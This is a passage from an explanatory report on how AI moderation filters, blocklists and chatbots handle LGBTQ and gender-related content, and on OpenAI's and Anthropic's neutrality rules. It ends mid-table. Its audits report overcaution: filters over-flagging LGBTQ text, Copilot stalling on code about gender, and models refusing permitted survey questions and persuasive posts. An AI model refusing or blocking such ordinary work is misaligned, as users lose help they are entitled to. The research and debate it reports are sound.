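Another audit, *Watching the Watchers* (2024), found a similar bias in commercial moderation services, using template sentences in which only the identity term changes. Every service tended to over-moderate sentences about LGBTQ people and people of colour, and the bias was strongest for LGBTQ people. Identity words had less effect when the rest of the sentence already scored highly, so they probably matter most in mild sentences like the dinner plan above. The services also struggled to detect hate speech that contains no openly hateful words, and Microsoft's Azure tool often missed hate speech in general. Raising or lowering the threshold would not fix both the over-moderation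 and the missed hate speech.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial tools, cites earlier evidence that Perspective over-moderates LGBTQ communities and "counter-speech" (replies that challenge hate). Counter-speech can be over-moderated because someone objecting to an insult often has to repeat it.

The choice of moderation tool also affects which messages are blocked. Fasching and Lelkes of the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania built sentences that combined "all" or "some", a group and a hateful phrase, then ran them through seven moderation systems. The systems agreed more about sentences on sexual orientation, race and gender than about those on education, interests or class. Mistral AI's moderation endpoint was the most likely to label a sentence hate speech. The results suggest that two businesses could run the same chatbot behind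 different filters and block different messages. However, the test sentences were meant to be hateful, so the results are weak evidence about how often filters wrongly block harmless text.

It is unclear how much of this companies have fixed. OpenAI has released a successor to the filter that Proebsting and colleagues tested, and Dai and colleagues ran both versions on the Wikipedia pages they used to study refusals. The older version, which they date to July 2024, flagged 12 of 3,774 entries, and the newer one flagged about 90 (pages that belong to more than one topic count more than once). The newer filter is therefore more restrictive on encyclopedia text, but most of its flags are for violence, so the increase doesn't show whether it makes more or fewer errors on LGBTQ text. To find out, someone would have to repeat the identity audit on the current tools. Proebsting and colleagues have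 published the data and code to do it.

### Lists of forbidden words

Some filters reject any text that contains a word on a list, without calculating a score. This method takes little computing power and is predictable, but it blocks a listed word in a dictionary entry just as it would in an insult.

Developers have used lists of banned words to clean training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a huge collection of web pages that Google assembled to train language models. Google removed every page containing any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. This filter was more likely to remove pages mentioning sexual orientation than pages mentioning race or ethnicity. In a sample of the removed pages, the researchers judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive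 nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore material the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing by and about gay people.

Removing pages from a model's training data has wider effects than blocking a message, which affects only one conversation. A model trained on less everyday writing about gay people has less to draw on when a user asks for some. Editing the blocklist doesn't fix a model that has already been trained, because the developer has to supply the missing text in further training. Developers have built many datasets since C4, but outsiders can't tell which chatbots, if any, still depend on blocklists like the one it used.

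The best-known list of blocked words in a finished product belongs to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types and is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. NYU Tandon's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that the list contained 1,170 words. GitHub had stored them as hashes, scrambled codes that let a program check for a word without displaying it. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal".

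In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, a user reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code containing words such as "gender" or "sex". The user called this a bug because GitHub had not documented it. Another user, who worked in the fashion industry, pointed out that age and gender are basic categories in that business and have nothing to do with politics. Hospitals and schools also need these categories for their records.

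In the blog post *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, a programmer made a small table of Canadian cities and asked Copilot to help write functions to look up each column. Copilot easily completed the functions for population, age, income and university education. It stalled on the percentages of immigrants and of transgender residents, and the programmer had to type those words by hand.

One possible explanation was that programmers rarely write code about immigrants or transgender people, so the model's training data had too few examples. To check, the programmer tried the table's column for the percentage of data scientists. Canadian censuses record immigration status but not whether someone works in data science, so code about data scientists should be even rarer. Copilot completed that function. A filter is therefore the more likely explanation, though this was one person's test of one table,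 and the programmer could not observe a filter directly.

Dolan-Gavitt thought that, altruism aside, the company mostly wanted to avoid the embarrassment of another viral story about AI going wrong. That concern is reasonable, because a tool that completes sentences could easily produce something ugly after "transgender people are", and a programmer loses little if it occasionally offers no completion. The problem is greater for someone whose whole project concerns gender, because the tool fails in file after file. The person who ran the Copilot test supported safety measures on sensitive subjects but worried that projects meant to help disadvantaged groups would get less assistance.

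It is unclear whether GitHub has fixed the problem. Its current documentation, the *Application card*, says that suggestions still pass through filters for harmful or offensive content, but it describes the filters in general terms and doesn't list the words that trigger them. The forum complaints concern automatic completion, so a satisfactory answer from Copilot's separate chat feature would not show that the problem is fixed.

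### Asking models to repeat Wikipedia

The audits above tested only filters. Dai and colleagues also tested the chatbots' underlying models in their Wikipedia exercise, AI Watchman. They chose Wikipedia because its tone is neutral, so if a filter flags its text, the subject is probably the reason.

Of the 421 topics, 401 came from the subject list of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and the other 20 were subjects that Chinese censors often target. The researchers sorted the topics into 52 categories. "Gender Issues" covers nine topics, including gender identity, gender roles, the pay gap and sexual harassment. The four topics under "LGBTQ Issues" are gender and LGBTQ, LGBTQ acceptance, LGBTQ attitudes and experiences, and same-sex marriage.

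The paper gives no refusal rate for either category, but neither was among the three categories refused most often by GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek or OpenAI's moderation endpoint. GPT-4.1, for example, refused the category of US political figures most often. The nearest result is that "Religion and LGBTQ Acceptance" was one of the three topics GPT-5 refused most within a category on religion and society. GPT-5 refused only 44 of 3,774 entries in its strictest round, so this may amount to a handful of pages.

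This is fairly good evidence that in the summer of 2025 these systems were not refusing encyclopedia articles about LGBTQ subjects on a large scale. The evidence doesn't cover fiction, personal messages or slang, where a filter is more likely to misread identity words.

The category totals also mix several causes. GPT-4.1 gave length as a reason in about 70 per cent of its refusals, although it had repeated hundreds of articles longer than one it refused for that reason. The moderation endpoint cited violence for 81.5 per cent of what it flagged, including a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. It could presumably flag a history of attacks on gay bars for the same reason. A user who saw a page about gay people blocked might then suspect prejudice, when the cause was the description of an attack.

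### Survey questions about homosexuality

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) found a higher refusal rate for LGBTQ subjects in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, a study of opinion in the Middle East and North Africa. They put questions from two large opinion surveys to 26 models. In one version of the prompt they told the model to imagine being a citizen of a particular country, and in another they asked how an average citizen would respond. They then compared the models' answers with those of real people in 16 countries.

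Of the 864 questions, 29 were classed as sensitive. The refusal rates below are for models trained to follow instructions, given English prompts that asked them to imagine being a citizen.

| Subject | Questions | Refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 3 | 42 |
| Other | 4 | 35 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12 |
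| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7 |

LGBTQ questions had the highest rate, nearly twice that for gender equality, but there were only three of them. The average for those three is reliable because each was asked for many countries and models, but we can't use it to predict how models would treat other LGBTQ questions. A single badly worded question could also account for much of the gap.

The models may have been reacting partly to being asked whether something can be "justified". One question asks how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The surveys use the same scale for violence and terrorism, and nearly all the instruction-following models refused questions of this kind.

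A refusal can also withhold a report of anti-gay opinion. In Libya, the average answer on homosexuality was 1.1, close to "never justifiable". One model refused the question when told to imagine being Libyan, but answered 1 when asked what an average Libyan would say. The refusal could frustrate a researcher or journalist, but their complaint would differ from that of a gay user whose own story is blocked.

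Zahraei and colleagues argue that the models often had a good answer ready when they refused. The researchers took the probabilities that a model gave to each possible next word at the moment of refusal, kept only those for the numbers on the survey's scale, and calculated the answer the model would have been expected to give. They scored this answer by its distance from the real survey average:

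score = 1 − (distance from the survey average ÷ length of the scale)

An answer of 1 to the Libyan question differs from the average by 0.1 on a scale that spans nine points, so it scores about 0.99. Across the sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld averaged 0.718, compared with 0.690 for those they gave freely. The researchers call this pattern an "alignment veto", meaning that safety training blocks an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. They raised one model's refusal rate from zero to 100 per cent by adjusting an internal signal associated with refusing, though they used only 20 prompts at each setting.

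Models refused LGBTQ questions more often than gender-equality questions. Zahraei and colleagues say that the models were reasonably accurate when they did answer LGBTQ questions, and that they answered gender-equality questions badly. But the paper's own figures show the same average score for both subjects, 0.58, so they don't support the claim that models knew more about LGBTQ subjects.

These refusals come from the models' training, so changing an external filter would not remove them. Across all 29 sensitive questions and all 26 models, the refusal rate fell from 24.1 per cent when the prompt asked a model to play a citizen to 17.6 per cent when it asked about an average citizen. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones, so a developer can evidently avoid the problem. Most of the other models were smaller ones that anyone can download, so their results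 are a poor guide to the large commercial chatbots.

### Gender-critical statements and the same filters

Filters that react to words about gender can also affect people who reject the idea of gender identity. In *Why does chat gpt freak out if you ask it about gender*, a May 2025 post on the British parenting forum Mumsnet, magnacarterr (2025) described asking ChatGPT whether men could become women and then writing "woman is only an adult human female". The user reported getting a red warning that the prompt had broken the content policy, and said the chat was deleted.

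The warning suggests a filter, because a model normally refuses in an ordinary reply. But another user in the same discussion asked ChatGPT to confirm that a woman is an adult human female and got a "yes", followed by notes on biology, law and gender identity. The two prompts differed in wording and in what had come before them, so it is impossible to tell what triggered the warning. This is one anonymous report, and it is weak evidence, just as a single screenshot of a blocked coming-out story would be.

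Dai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's definition of "hate", which includes content that expresses hatred based on gender or sexual orientation. A bare definition of "woman" expresses no hatred, but similar phrases may often appear beside insults to transgender people in the training data. If they do, the phrase would raise the score, just as "gay" does in the invented example.

The paired-prompt tests do not settle the question. Greene and Shapiro drew questions from headlines that OpenAI's endpoint had flagged, and most of the questions were on LGBT subjects. But they did not report how many of those headlines were friendly and how many hostile, so the result could support either side's complaint. In January 2024 the endpoint passed nearly all of Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's prompts, including requests to argue that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments. Evidently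 a politely worded gender-critical argument could pass, at least in that version.

Developers can use OpenAI's endpoint, so a direct comparison would be easy. A tester could submit several hundred civil sentences from each camp, such as "a woman is an adult human female" and "trans women are women", and compare how often the endpoint flags each set. The test would also need to include real abuse aimed at both groups, because a filter that passes every civil sentence may do so only because it flags very little.

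## Answers that change the wording or framing of gender questions

Even a chatbot that answers every question about transgender people can draw complaints about how it answers. In October 2026, QueerAF, a British LGBTQ newsletter, published an investigation into the vocabulary chatbots use on the subject. It argued that chatbots repeatedly reframe transgender people as a legal or medical topic.

### 504 answers about transgender people

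Parsons (2026) reports in *Revealed* that Chloe Turner, who researches transgender disinformation at Goldsmiths in London, asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT 168 questions based on a survey of QueerAF's readers. The questions covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. Of the 504 answers, 94 per cent contained at least one legal or medical term. The legal terms included the Equality Act and the UK Supreme Court's 2025 ruling that "sex" in that Act means biological sex. The medical terms included the National Health Service, the language of diagnosis, and the Cass Review, an official review of gender care for children in England.

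When asked "Why are some people transgender?", all three chatbots replied that scientists do not fully know, and pointed to a mixture of biological and other factors. ChatGPT added that being transgender is not generally thought to be a choice or the result of poor parenting. Parsons objects that these answers, which many readers would call careful, present being transgender as something for science to explain, when many people now see it as one part of human diversity.

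Turner concludes that the chatbots' "neutral middle" is "not neutral at all". A chatbot that avoids taking sides tends to rely on courts and health services, because most people accept their authority. But relying on them is already a choice about whose knowledge counts. If a chatbot explains non-binary people through statutes and clinical research, it treats them as a matter for judges and doctors and leaves out what they know about their own lives. The answer could be one-sided even if every sentence in it were true.

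Turner is right that choosing authorities means taking a position, but a different choice wouldn't necessarily be less partisan. Answers based on transgender people's own accounts would often assume that gender identity makes someone a man or a woman, which gender-critical people deny. Some transgender people also depend on the medical framing, since the usual route to legal recognition in the UK requires a diagnosis.

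The 94 per cent figure is weak support for the argument. Some of the questions were about policy or healthcare, and someone who asks how to get hormones needs to hear about the NHS. An answer also counted if it used just one of the terms, so an answer about a transgender novelist that mentioned the NHS once would score the same as an answer entirely about the Cass Review.

Length alone can raise the share of answers that contain a legal or medical term. Suppose each sentence has a one-in-four chance of containing one, independently of the others. About 94 per cent of ten-sentence answers would then contain at least one, because the chance that all ten sentences avoid such terms is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06.

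The figure also has no comparison group, because all 504 answers come from three chatbots answering 168 questions on transgender subjects. A chatbot would probably bring up biology too if asked why some people are gay or left-handed. If matching questions about gay people also scored 90 per cent, the finding would be about how chatbots explain people in general, whereas a score of 30 per cent would make Turner's case much stronger.

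In QueerAF's *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026), Kyle Taylor writes that a question about what "non-binary" means can bring back a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex. Taylor also describes Maureen, an invented mother whose child has just come out as transgender. She asks whether it is normal for the child's school to require pupils to use either the toilets for the sex recorded at their birth or a separate individual one. Gemini told her that it was, and advised her to check that the alternative toilet was practical "rather than raising an objection to the rule itself", although she had not asked whether to object. This nudges her towards accepting a rule that people still dispute, though one could defend the advice as realistic.

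QueerAF rated the chatbots more favourably than its headline suggested. It judged four in five answers fully accurate and two-thirds free of anything acutely harmful, which surprised Taylor. The remaining third would be a more serious matter than the 94 per cent if the ratings hold up, but they are one organisation's judgments.

### Stories about gay and straight characters

The academic study *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2026) has a comparison group, which QueerAF's count lacks. The researchers asked four models that anyone can download to play out everyday scenes involving a landlord and tenant, a doctor and patient, friends, colleagues, or a professor writing a letter of recommendation. In each scene, they changed only the description of one person. Some descriptions were queer ("gay man", "trans woman"), some didn't specify either way ("man", "person"), and some specified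 that the person was not queer ("straight woman", "cis man"). They collected 18,600 texts from each model for each type of scene.

When Google's Gemma 3 played a cis man and was asked about holiday plans, it wrote about ageing parents and a small family gathering. When it played a gay man, it wrote about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Neither reply is objectionable, and plenty of gay men could tell a story like the second, but the researchers wanted to know whether the models produced such stories repeatedly.

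They sorted the texts into topics and compared how often each topic came up for each group:

topic divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)

Here p is a topic's share of the texts about one group, q is its share for the other, m is their average, and Σ adds up the results for all topics. Two groups with the same mix of topics score 0, and two with no topics in common score 1. If straight employees talk about deadlines in 90 per cent of their scenes and discrimination in 10 per cent, while gay employees talk about each in half of theirs, the score is about 0.15.

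The topics of queer characters' conversations differed from those of other characters by more than chance would explain. Queer characters talked more about pronouns, misgendering and conflict over their identity, and doctors steered them towards sexual health or transition. The gap remained when the researchers compared them with characters labelled "straight" or "cis", so it can't be explained just by the model treating any label in its instructions as a cue for what the scene should cover.

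Ghosal and colleagues then removed the identity words from some of the conversations between friends and showed each edited text to three LGBTQ raters. They estimated that the character's identity was still evident in 38 per cent of Gemma's texts about queer people and 74 per cent of those by Meta's Llama 3.3. These estimates depend on the researchers' debatable choice to count a rating at the midpoint of the scale as a vote for "queer". The sample was also small, at 204 texts per model.

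The researchers accept that stories about discrimination should mention it more often for people who face more of it, but they see no reason for a gay tenant's chat about a lease to mention discrimination more often. Models seem able to avoid such unwarranted differences, since their letters of recommendation covered nearly the same topics for queer students as for others.

### Warnings on challenged books

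In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) looked for added warnings, a different kind of reframing. They chose 200 books that people had formally tried to remove from American schools or libraries, and 200 of similar age and genre with no recorded challenge. They put 17 prompts about each book to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 40,800 answers in February 2026.

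The models refused 30 times, or 0.07 per cent of the time, but their tone changed when they discussed the challenged books. Answers about these books contained cautions such as "mature content" 44.6 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for other books. Hedges such as "it depends" were 3.2 percentage points more common. All six models showed both patterns. Claude had the smallest gap in cautions, at 8.4 points, and Gemini the largest, at 15.3.

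How much extra caution the challenged books attracted depended heavily on the question.

| What the user asked | Extra warnings for challenged books (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Explain, for a library catalogue, why people have challenged this book | 19.0 |
| Should my 14-year-old read it? | 13.5 |
| Do you recommend it? | 5.8 |
| What are its main themes? | 3.9 |
| What is it about? | 2.7 |
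| What are its most controversial or explicit scenes? | −1.5 |

The gap is largest when users ask why a book was challenged, but that comparison is the least informative because any answer has to mention what people objected to. A parent asking about a book for a 14-year-old probably wants to be warned as well. Plot summaries are a better test of what a chatbot adds unasked, and the gap nearly disappears in them.

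The study is only partly about gender. Only a quarter of the challenged books were on the list for LGBTQ themes, while 40 per cent were there for sexual content. The list includes both *Fifty Shades of Grey* and *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick. Yu and colleagues report the warnings for all the challenged books together, so readers cannot tell whether *And Tango Makes Three* received any.

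They also argue that models exaggerate the link between challenged books and sex. The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5 per cent of answers about challenged books, although only about 65 per cent of those books contain any. But they also mentioned it in 44.5 per cent of answers about the other books, of which only about 5 per cent contain any. The models therefore overstated sexual content in both groups, and the difference between the groups was smaller in their answers (43 points) than in the books themselves (about 60). Keyword searches may also have counted statements that a book contains no sex as mentions of sexual content.

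### Three answers to "What is a woman?"

Gender-critical users complain that chatbots replace their words with contested ones. For example, a user writes "biological sex" and the reply says "sex assigned at birth". People who prefer the second phrase say it describes what happens: somebody looks at a baby and enters a sex on a form. Gender-critical people answer that "assigned" makes an observation sound like a decision and suggests that the form could be wrong about what the person is. In rare cases, a baby's anatomy is ambiguous and doctors do have to decide.

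This complaint is similar to QueerAF's. Both are about chatbots borrowing the language of institutions, but the institutions are different. Many American medical bodies write "assigned at birth", while the UK Supreme Court wrote "biological sex", so a chatbot that follows official usage will annoy different people depending on whose usage it follows. Turner's method would also work for measuring how often chatbots replace a user's terms, if someone counted how often a user writes "biological sex" and the chatbot answers with "assigned", and how often the reverse happens.

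The trouble is greatest when the question is about the word itself.

| Answer to "What is a woman?" | What it presupposes | Who objects |
|---|---|---|
| "An adult human female." | Sex decides. A transgender woman is not a woman, and a transgender man is. | Most transgender people and their supporters, who say it defines them out of who they are |
| "An adult who identifies as a woman." | Gender identity decides. A transgender woman is a woman, and a transgender man is not. | Gender-critical people, who call it circular and say it leaves female people without a word of their own |
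| "The word has two meanings, one based on sex and one on gender identity, and people disagree about which should apply." | Both meanings are legitimate and the matter is open. | Anyone on either side who thinks the matter is closed |

How a chatbot defines "woman" affects its later answers. A user might go on to ask whether women can get prostate cancer. The answer is no if "woman" means an adult female and yes if it includes transgender women, and a transgender woman who reads "no" may ignore a symptom. A chatbot that has explained both meanings has to give a longer but safer answer that specifies which bodies it is talking about.

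An answer that gives both meanings of "woman" can still favor one. "A woman is an adult female, though some activists use the word more broadly" and "A woman is anyone who identifies as one, though critics insist on biology" each state one meaning in the chatbot's own voice and attribute the other to activists or critics. A test that checked only whether both meanings appeared would pass both answers.

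### GLAAD's guidance and its critics

In June 2026, GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* made five main recommendations to developers about such choices. Companies should train models on material that reflects LGBTQ people's lives accurately, and consult LGBTQ experts early. They should check that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as screening job applicants, do not discriminate. They should also keep people in charge of moderation, stop systems from guessing users' sexual orientation or gender identity, and open their work to outside researchers. GLAAD puts training data first because thousands of apps run on a handful of models, so a bias in one model spreads to all the products built on it.

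GLAAD cites researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who warn against models that tie "woman" too rigidly to "uterus" or "estrogen". Such a model might give a transgender woman useless or harmful medical advice. It might also misjudge a woman who has been through menopause or had a hysterectomy, so the concern applies whatever one's view of gender identity. GLAAD's own vocabulary is less neutral, since it includes "sex assigned-at-birth", the phrase that gender-critical users complain about.

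GLAAD also objects to "both-sidesism", meaning giving discredited claims the same standing as established research. In its example, from April 2025, GLAAD asked Meta's Llama 4 about "unwanted same-sex attraction", and the approaches listed in the model's answer included conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. The major American medical organisations condemn the practice, so listing it as one option among several is misleading.

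Conservative media attacked the guidance within days. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI* mocked it as a demand for gayer software and highlighted a line by GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis: "Neutrality is no longer an option." It also presented GLAAD as wanting companies to censor homophobic speech while leaving gay expression alone.

Its criticism of GLAAD's evidence deserves more attention than the jokes. GLAAD quotes a companion chatbot, Replika, calling for the killing of gay and transgender people. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the study behind that quotation used anonymous Reddit posts that left out what the user had typed, so nobody can tell whether the user had asked for such a response. Another of GLAAD's quotations, in which a gay person is "thought of as a prostitute", came from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.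 The study that reported it also found large improvements by the time ChatGPT appeared.

These are fair objections to using the quotations as evidence about current chatbots. GLAAD concedes that some of its findings concern older models, but says outsiders effectively cannot check whether the problems persist because companies keep their training secret. That overstates the difficulty, since outsiders can test what a model writes without seeing its training data, as Ghosal's and Yu's teams did. The critics mentioned the complaint about conversion therapy but did not dispute the Llama 4 test.

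On neutrality, Ellis was telling companies to design for safety deliberately. She did not write that chatbots should campaign. But in the same letter she objects to training data that presents "issues of equal rights" as "controversial", and there the critics have a point. People disagree about whether women's sport is an issue of equal rights for transgender athletes or for female ones, so a developer who followed her advice on that question would be taking a side.

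WorldNetDaily, a conservative site, ran the same story under the headline *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression* (Segrest, 2026). GLAAD's example concerned "a transgender woman", whom the site's summary called a "man who thinks he's a woman". A chatbot asked to summarise both pages would have to choose a term for this person.

### Could any wording satisfy both sides?

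For many practical questions, a chatbot can probably find wording that both gender-critical readers and supporters of transgender people accept. In Taylor's article about Maureen, the school refers to the sex "recorded" at birth, not "assigned". A gender-critical reader could accept "recorded" because it leaves open whether the record is correct, and the article appears in a publication that campaigns for transgender people. Medical advice can address everyone it applies to by naming the organ, as in "if you have a prostate". But some women resent phrases like "people with a cervix" when they replace "women". Fewer would mind "women, and anyone else with a cervix".

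A chatbot can attribute a loaded term to the people who use it. For example, it can write "treatment that supporters call gender-affirming care" once and then refer to hormones or surgery, whichever applies. Readers on both sides may find this fussy, but they can see that the chatbot has not adopted the label.

Another approach is for the chatbot to copy the user's terms, such as "biological males" or "trans women". That respects the user's choice and suits a post that will go out under the user's name, where a silent change of terms comes close to the redirection that Greene and Shapiro measured. It works less well for questions of fact, because two people who ask the same thing in different terms would each have their own vocabulary confirmed without learning that the other's existed. A user with no settled view would get one side's terms just because they happened to use them.

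OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules on neutral wording don't help much with "What is a woman?", because people disagree about the category itself and any short answer has to draw its boundary somewhere. Context often settles which definition to give. A biology pupil revising reproduction needs the one based on sex, and somebody asking what a transgender friend means by "I'm a woman" needs the one based on identity. When the user gives no context, the least bad default is to give both definitions.

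Pronouns are even harder to keep neutral. If a user asks for a profile of a transgender woman, using "she" accepts her account of herself and using "he" rejects it. Using "they" as a compromise may satisfy neither side, because she may take it as a refusal to call her a woman and a gender-critical reader may take it as a refusal to call her a man. A writer can avoid pronouns for a paragraph by repeating her surname, but over a full page both sides will notice.

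## OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules on political neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their chatbots to be even-handed in political disputes and accurate about facts. Each has published rules for this and a test of how well its models follow them. The two aims are hard to combine on gender identity because people disagree about which parts of the subject are matters of fact.

### OpenAI's revisions since 2024

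OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024. It wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that people should be able to understand and discuss the choices behind a model's behaviour. One of the draft's defaults was "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

In February 2025, OpenAI rewrote its *Model Spec* (2025) around "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore and debate any subject without arbitrary restrictions. The document separated fixed rules from defaults that users or developers could override. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec much better than its best system from May 2024, but said that part of the gain might come from changes to the rules.

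OpenAI made two revisions in 2026 that bear on gender. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) records an August change to how models should handle false or unsupported premises in a user's question. On 29 October, its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the Spec organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this version includes a new default on following relevant social norms. That default may be hard to apply to gender, because using a person's chosen pronouns is ordinary courtesy in some workplaces and disputed in others.

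The details below come from the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company issued less than three weeks after publishing its test of political bias. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice.

### How OpenAI's rules apply to gender questions

OpenAI (2025) sets different rules for factual and moral questions. On a factual question, the model should rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. It should, however, clearly say that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide are wrong.

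Under this scheme, whether transgender women keep a physical advantage looks like a factual question, and whether they should compete in women's events looks like a moral one. The exception is harder to apply because campaigners on both sides describe their cause as a defence of human rights.

When there are several significant views on a subject, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and allot space according to how widely each view is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Those two measures can conflict. Most Americans in the Gallup poll mentioned earlier favoured restrictions, but the poll doesn't provide evidence about muscle or bone. The rule also leaves open whether to measure acceptance among the public, specialists or the courts.

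OpenAI tells the model to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics unless it is quoting someone or citing a source. This rule supports attributing loaded labels to the people who use them, but it doesn't help a model choose between "biological male" and "assigned male at birth".

OpenAI's Spec makes neutrality the default, but the model should argue one side when a user asks for it. OpenAI's examples include an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys and a case for Stalin as a good leader, to which the model should add a note about the millions of deaths. By that standard, refusing to write the post about transgender women in women's sport, for either side, would break OpenAI's own rules. GPT-5 refused 13 of the 40 posts that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues requested in 2025, six months after the turn to intellectual freedom. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its released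 models do not yet fully follow it.

A stricter rule, which neither users nor developers can switch off, bars the model from writing political material designed to manipulate an individual or a demographic group. One of OpenAI's examples is a letter meant to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. ChatGPT could therefore write a general post against transgender women's inclusion, but not one designed to play on the fears of mothers with teenage daughters. The rule would also bar a post supporting inclusion if it were designed to exploit the guilt of young liberal women.

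Developers have more freedom to change the default. In another example, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model complies, and the user may never learn about the instruction. A gender-critical charity and a transgender charity could likewise use the same model to build chatbots that give opposite answers to "What is a woman?" In ChatGPT itself, though, OpenAI does not want third-party customisation to introduce biases that leave users less able to form informed opinions.

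The rule on hateful content is also fixed. It protects groups defined by "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." and forbids slurs, insults and demeaning language. The list doesn't name gender identity, though "etc." could include it. The model may discuss or quote hateful material for educational purposes. It should refuse to supply taunts for a schoolmate who is gay, but that example doesn't show how the rule applies to a civil post that calls transgender women male, which some readers will find demeaning.

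Two of OpenAI's examples deal directly with gender identity. In the first, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and allows only a yes or no answer. OpenAI gives "Yes" as the correct answer and counts a lecture on the question's complexity as a violation. In the second, a user asks for a short paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people is outdated and harmful. The model should write it, and OpenAI's sample answer cites the findings of "major medical bodies".

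Both examples are easy cases. Almost everyone would accept a wrong pronoun to avoid a nuclear war, but that doesn't help a model decide which pronoun to use in an ordinary profile. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples in the October 2026 edition have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The same is true of these older ones. Another, presented as a question with no moral ambiguity, is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Changing a few words would turn it into the disputed question of whether transgender athletes should be allowed to compete, where supporters of inclusion often point out that sport already tolerates natural advantages such as height.

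### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude’s constitution* describes the document as the final authority on the company's vision for the model. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic uses the text at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training material. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

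Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side of a political divide. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally keep its own opinions on hot-button issues to itself. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a view it does not hold.

Anthropic's constitution limits this reticence mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is for the roundness of the earth, Claude should say so plainly even if some people dislike the answer. Many questions about gender fall somewhere between these two examples, but the mention of ambiguous evidence is useful because it allows for factual questions that nobody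 can yet answer with confidence.

Anthropic gives more specific instructions in the system prompts it publishes for its own apps. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had rewritten Claude's prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to encourage neutral terminology. Claude should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which Pi's one-sided reply about women's tournaments would have failed. The test requires describing a position so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own.

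Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives more detail on persuasive writing. When asked to argue for a position, Claude should present the best case its defenders would make, and should decline only for very extreme positions, such as calls for endangering children or for targeted political violence. It should end with opposing views or factual disputes, even when it agrees with the position. A user who asked for the sports post would get the full argument followed by objections to it. This is a form of reframing, but the user can see the added paragraph and delete it. The treatment is also equal if Claude adds a similar paragraph to a post arguing the opposite.

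Anthropic also trains for neutrality by rewarding answers that fit written descriptions of character. In one that Anthropic has published, Claude says its role is "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* quoted a different line, about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and concluded that the company was moving Claude towards current US political demands. The timing makes that plausible, since the federal government had begun pressing AI companies over "woke" models that summer. But Anthropic had been reporting political-bias results for each new model since February 2025, so the pressure cannot explain all of its work on neutrality.

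### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published on 9 October 2025, describes a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote five prompts for each topic, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Another AI model, GPT-5, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1.

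The grader checked for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political emotion, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side of a contested issue more fully than the other, and refusing to engage without good reason.

Suppose a user asks, "Why are bigots trying to drive trans women out of sport?" Answer A begins, "You're right to be furious. These bans are cruel, and there is no honest case for them." Answer B explains that supporters of the restrictions usually cite fairness and safety, then gives the case against the restrictions at similar length. The scores below are invented, and the last row is a plain average.

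| Fault | Answer A | Answer B |
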